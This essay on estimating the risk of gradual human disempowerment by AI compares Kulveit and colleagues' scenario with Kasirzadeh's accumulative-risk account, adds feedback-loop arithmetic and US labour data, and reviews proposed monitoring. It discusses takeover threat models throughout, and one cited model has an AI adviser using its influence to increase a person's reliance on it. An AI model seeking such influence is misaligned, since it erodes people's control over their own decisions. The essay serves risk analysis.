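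For example, suppose the first two premises are true and Carlsmith's figures for the fourth and sixth are right. The overall probability is then 0.65 × 0.95, or about 0.62, times the probabilities of the third and fifth premises. Estimates for the third include 15% and 80%, and estimates for the fifth include 5% and 95%. The lower pair gives an overall probability of 0.5%, and the higher pair gives 47%.

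## Applying the method to gradual disempowerment

Carlsmith's premises form a chain, so people who disagree about takeover can at least say which premise they dispute. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment consists of many small changes that speed one another up, rather than a chain of premises.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument rests on the premise that economies, cultures and states depend on people's work and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but the dependence is easier to overlook than these deliberate acts because no institution has ever been able to do without people.

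Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money from work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans making the decisions will lose out to companies that don't. Employers and workers who expect this will invest less in training, which makes people less useful and speeds up their replacement by AI. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

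Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how many people it hurts.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, so a government takes a risk if it mistreats the population they come from. AI could replace all three groups. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting states to rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens.

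When one of these systems corrects another, it can create a new weakness. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people keep an income but now depend on the government, which no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

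*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive scenario, a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Disinformation, hacking and mass surveillance have destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and a financial crash, riots and wars follow.

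Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs no such trigger and could run its course during an economic boom. Because Kasirzadeh's scenario does need one, an analyst can at least divide its last part into the chance of the trigger and the chance that it causes permanent collapse. In an invented example, a cyberattack of this kind has a 2% chance of happening each year. If it had a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a resilient society and a 10% chance in a fragile one, the yearly risk would be 0.002% in the first and 0.2% in the second. Security engineers could help estimate the chance of an attack, but estimating how fragile society will have become by then is much harder.

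Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by saying that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Greater interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why people could never recover from it.

### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that people would still own capital and receive the income from it after wages disappeared, and that they could tax anything AI systems earned. Power would then end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials rather than with AI. The post also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them.

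Kulveit and colleagues give a historical reason to doubt that ownership is enough to keep power. English landowners started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. However, they lost it to other people, so the example is weak evidence that owners would lose power to AI.

The objection also depends on which harm the analyst has in mind. For most people, losing their influence to a small elite may be almost as bad as losing it to AI. An analyst who asks about "human disempowerment" without saying whether the elite loses influence too will get answers to two different questions. According to a guess in the post, the disempowerment of everyone, with AI that is technically aligned, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a much more pessimistic estimate by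 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch's estimate isn't limited to cases where alignment succeeds, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

The post's other main objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from powerful AI. Kulveit answered similar arguments in another post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People tell him that the state will fix the economy, that culture and democracy will fix the state, and that economics or government will fix culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems would be weakening from a common cause, which is that they need people less. Kulveit adds that companies and governments will build the most capable AI, so it may serve those institutions instead of the public. This is a good reply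 to anyone who assumes that aligned AI would solve the problem automatically, but it doesn't show that people would fail to notice the problem and act in time.

Jedlička (2026) makes that point more forcefully in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complaining that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and has citizens resist surveillance, although governments respond by increasing it. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit's group estimates how strong the opposition would be, and the outcome may depend on that.

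### Why the scenario is hard to divide

The harm is difficult to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful starting point, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It describes influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale is only conceptual, so two experts could agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether its citizens are at 0.3 or 0.6. Also, nobody could confirm in 2050 that a loss of influence was permanent.

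Analysts also start the process in different places. Chin's flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts with AI displacing workers and ends with people unable to afford to live, though Chin notes that this kind of risk has no single defining event. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture. In its account, a culture that no longer serves people produces bad politics and then bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and damages culture further.

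The chain rule works with steps in any order, but here the same conditions keep recurring at different levels. Job losses change politics, and the new policies cause more job losses, so "AI has displaced workers" is not a step that happens once and leads to the next. A standard Bayesian network can't contain such loops, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method covers this kind of risk.

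An analyst can get around the ban on loops by giving each condition a separate entry for every year, so that politics in 2030 affects jobs in 2031. But this takes a lot of estimates. If the model records only whether human influence is high or low in the economy, culture and politics, and each depends on all three in the previous year, it needs 24 conditional probabilities. If these change every year as AI improves, a model covering 25 years needs 600, and few of them concern anything experts have observed.

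### How feedback magnifies small errors

Even a much simpler model shows why the links between the parts matter so much. Suppose that a first change leads, through its effects on other systems, to a further change g times as large. That change leads to another, again g times as large, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

times the first change.

| Share passed on in each round (g) | Total after two rounds of feedback | Eventual total |
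|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | No limit |

Suppose we could measure people's influence over their government, and automation directly reduced it by 2%. The eventual loss would be 10% if g is 0.8 and 40% if g is 0.95. An expert who says 0.9 when the true value is 0.95 is off by only about 5%. That would be an excellent estimate for most steps in a threat model, and in a chain of steps it would change the total by about 5%. Here, the expert would predict an eventual loss of 20%, half the true figure.

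Averaging the experts' answers doesn't solve this. If g is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.95, the average total is 12.5, but putting the average g of 0.875 into the formula gives 8. If some experts think g might be 1 or more, the formula gives no finite answer, because the change keeps growing until something outside the model stops it.

Waiting for data helps less than one might expect, because early figures could look much the same whether society was heading for a modest loss or a severe one. After two rounds of feedback, the total for 0.95 is only 17% higher than the total for 0.8, although it will eventually be four times as large.

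The formula also shows how much Jedlička's criticism matters. If opposition reverses enough of each change to lower g from 0.9 to 0.6, the total falls from 10 to 2.5. In a real society, g wouldn't stay constant, since opposition might grow as people lose more, or weaken as they lose the means to resist. Either would make the total even harder to predict.

### What labour economists can measure

The evidence is much better for one part of the process, the effect of AI on paid work. Governments publish labour statistics every month or quarter, so economists can soon learn whether their forecasts were right. Few experts on the other parts get such regular feedback.

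Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that US workers received 52.8% of the value they produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947. The share was 53.7% a quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that, on a different measure, workers' share has fallen below half for the first time since 1929.

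Kulveit and colleagues, using a third set of figures, wrote in 2025 that labour's share had stayed at around 60% for over a century. The gap between their 60% and the latest figure of under 50% reflects a difference in definitions, not a real change. Still, the bureau's own series has fallen by 11 points since 2000, so it is less stable than theirs.

AI can't explain all of that fall. In 2017, years before language models could do office work, the bureau was already writing about a long decline. Economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. AI might explain some of the recent decline, but a drop of 0.9 points in one quarter isn't enough to show that it does.

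Jobs data come closer to isolating AI's effect. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report found that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

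The number of missing jobs depends on the trend the researchers chose. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, almost half of the gap would disappear. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

They also found that entry-level job postings in industries that use AI widely were 3–8% below their 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but almost unchanged across the whole economy. This is better evidence because it compares industries instead of relying on a trend. However, some industries that adopted AI early, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes. Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would be more convincing.

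Economists and journalists interpret the labour market very differently. An *Economist* headline from September 2026, listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page, reads "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here". Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that jobs created by new technologies can be hard to capture in standard statistics, so economists may see old jobs vanish before they can count the new ones.

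An analyst can trust labour economists more on how many jobs there will be next year than on how many jobs AI has removed. The analyst can check the forecast against next year's statistics, but the estimate of jobs removed depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Why income doesn't measure influence

None of these figures shows that people are losing political influence. Retired Americans earn little from work, yet politicians listen closely to them because they vote in large numbers. Labour's share of income could also fall while taxes and benefits make up the difference. But retired people live in a state that still depends on other people's work, so their example can't show what would happen in a state that needed almost nobody's work.

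Good figures wouldn't be reassuring either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has automated everything, so an analyst who watched only wages would see the best figures just before the collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader set of indicators. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI creates. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how well democratic processes still affect outcomes. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a whole system serves people.

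Even a complete set of such indicators would leave out the links, which determine g. Labour economists can study wages and political scientists can study lobbying, but the analyst needs to know how much falling wages change laws and how much those laws then change wages. Kulveit observes that specialists in one field tend to miss this kind of joint failure because they assume the other systems are working. Researchers could study a link directly by checking whether laws follow public opinion less closely in US states that have lost more jobs to automation. Many of these states would also differ from the rest in other ways, but even a rough estimate would be more useful than another measure of job losses.

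### Simulations, monitoring and history

Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations that update several connected quantities step by step, which allows them to include feedback loops. The main difficulty is checking the simulations against history and experiments. Experts also have to guess a value for every link between quantities, and a simulation can show what follows from those guesses but can't make them more accurate. Simulations are most useful for finding the values at which a small change grows into a large one.

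Researchers have begun with smaller systems. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI system. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, and their reliance grows with use and fades with disuse. An adviser can therefore use its influence to gain more. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, which may be the main benefit of having an adviser.

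*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It distinguishes these from the more permanent, structural loss in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, but describes a possible connection. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well, yet still outcompete people working alone. Measuring how individuals use AI can't show whether this is happening across an economy.

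Monitoring is also at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even for military AI alone. It suggests that researchers might later detect the process by tracking the same systems over time. Since early data can't reliably distinguish a mild process from a severe one, governments shouldn't wait for a clear trend before acting. They could also monitor whether changes remain reversible, for example by having an agency run an essential service without AI for a day. If staff could run the service this way last year but can't now, the agency has become less able to stop relying on AI, regardless of what has happened to wages.

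Historical comparisons can provide rough evidence about the links. Researchers could compare how responsive governments were before and after they began receiving large oil revenues. The results would probably depend on the institutions that already existed. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even oil-rich governments have needed people as soldiers and officials, so these cases can't show how a state would behave if AI could do those jobs too.
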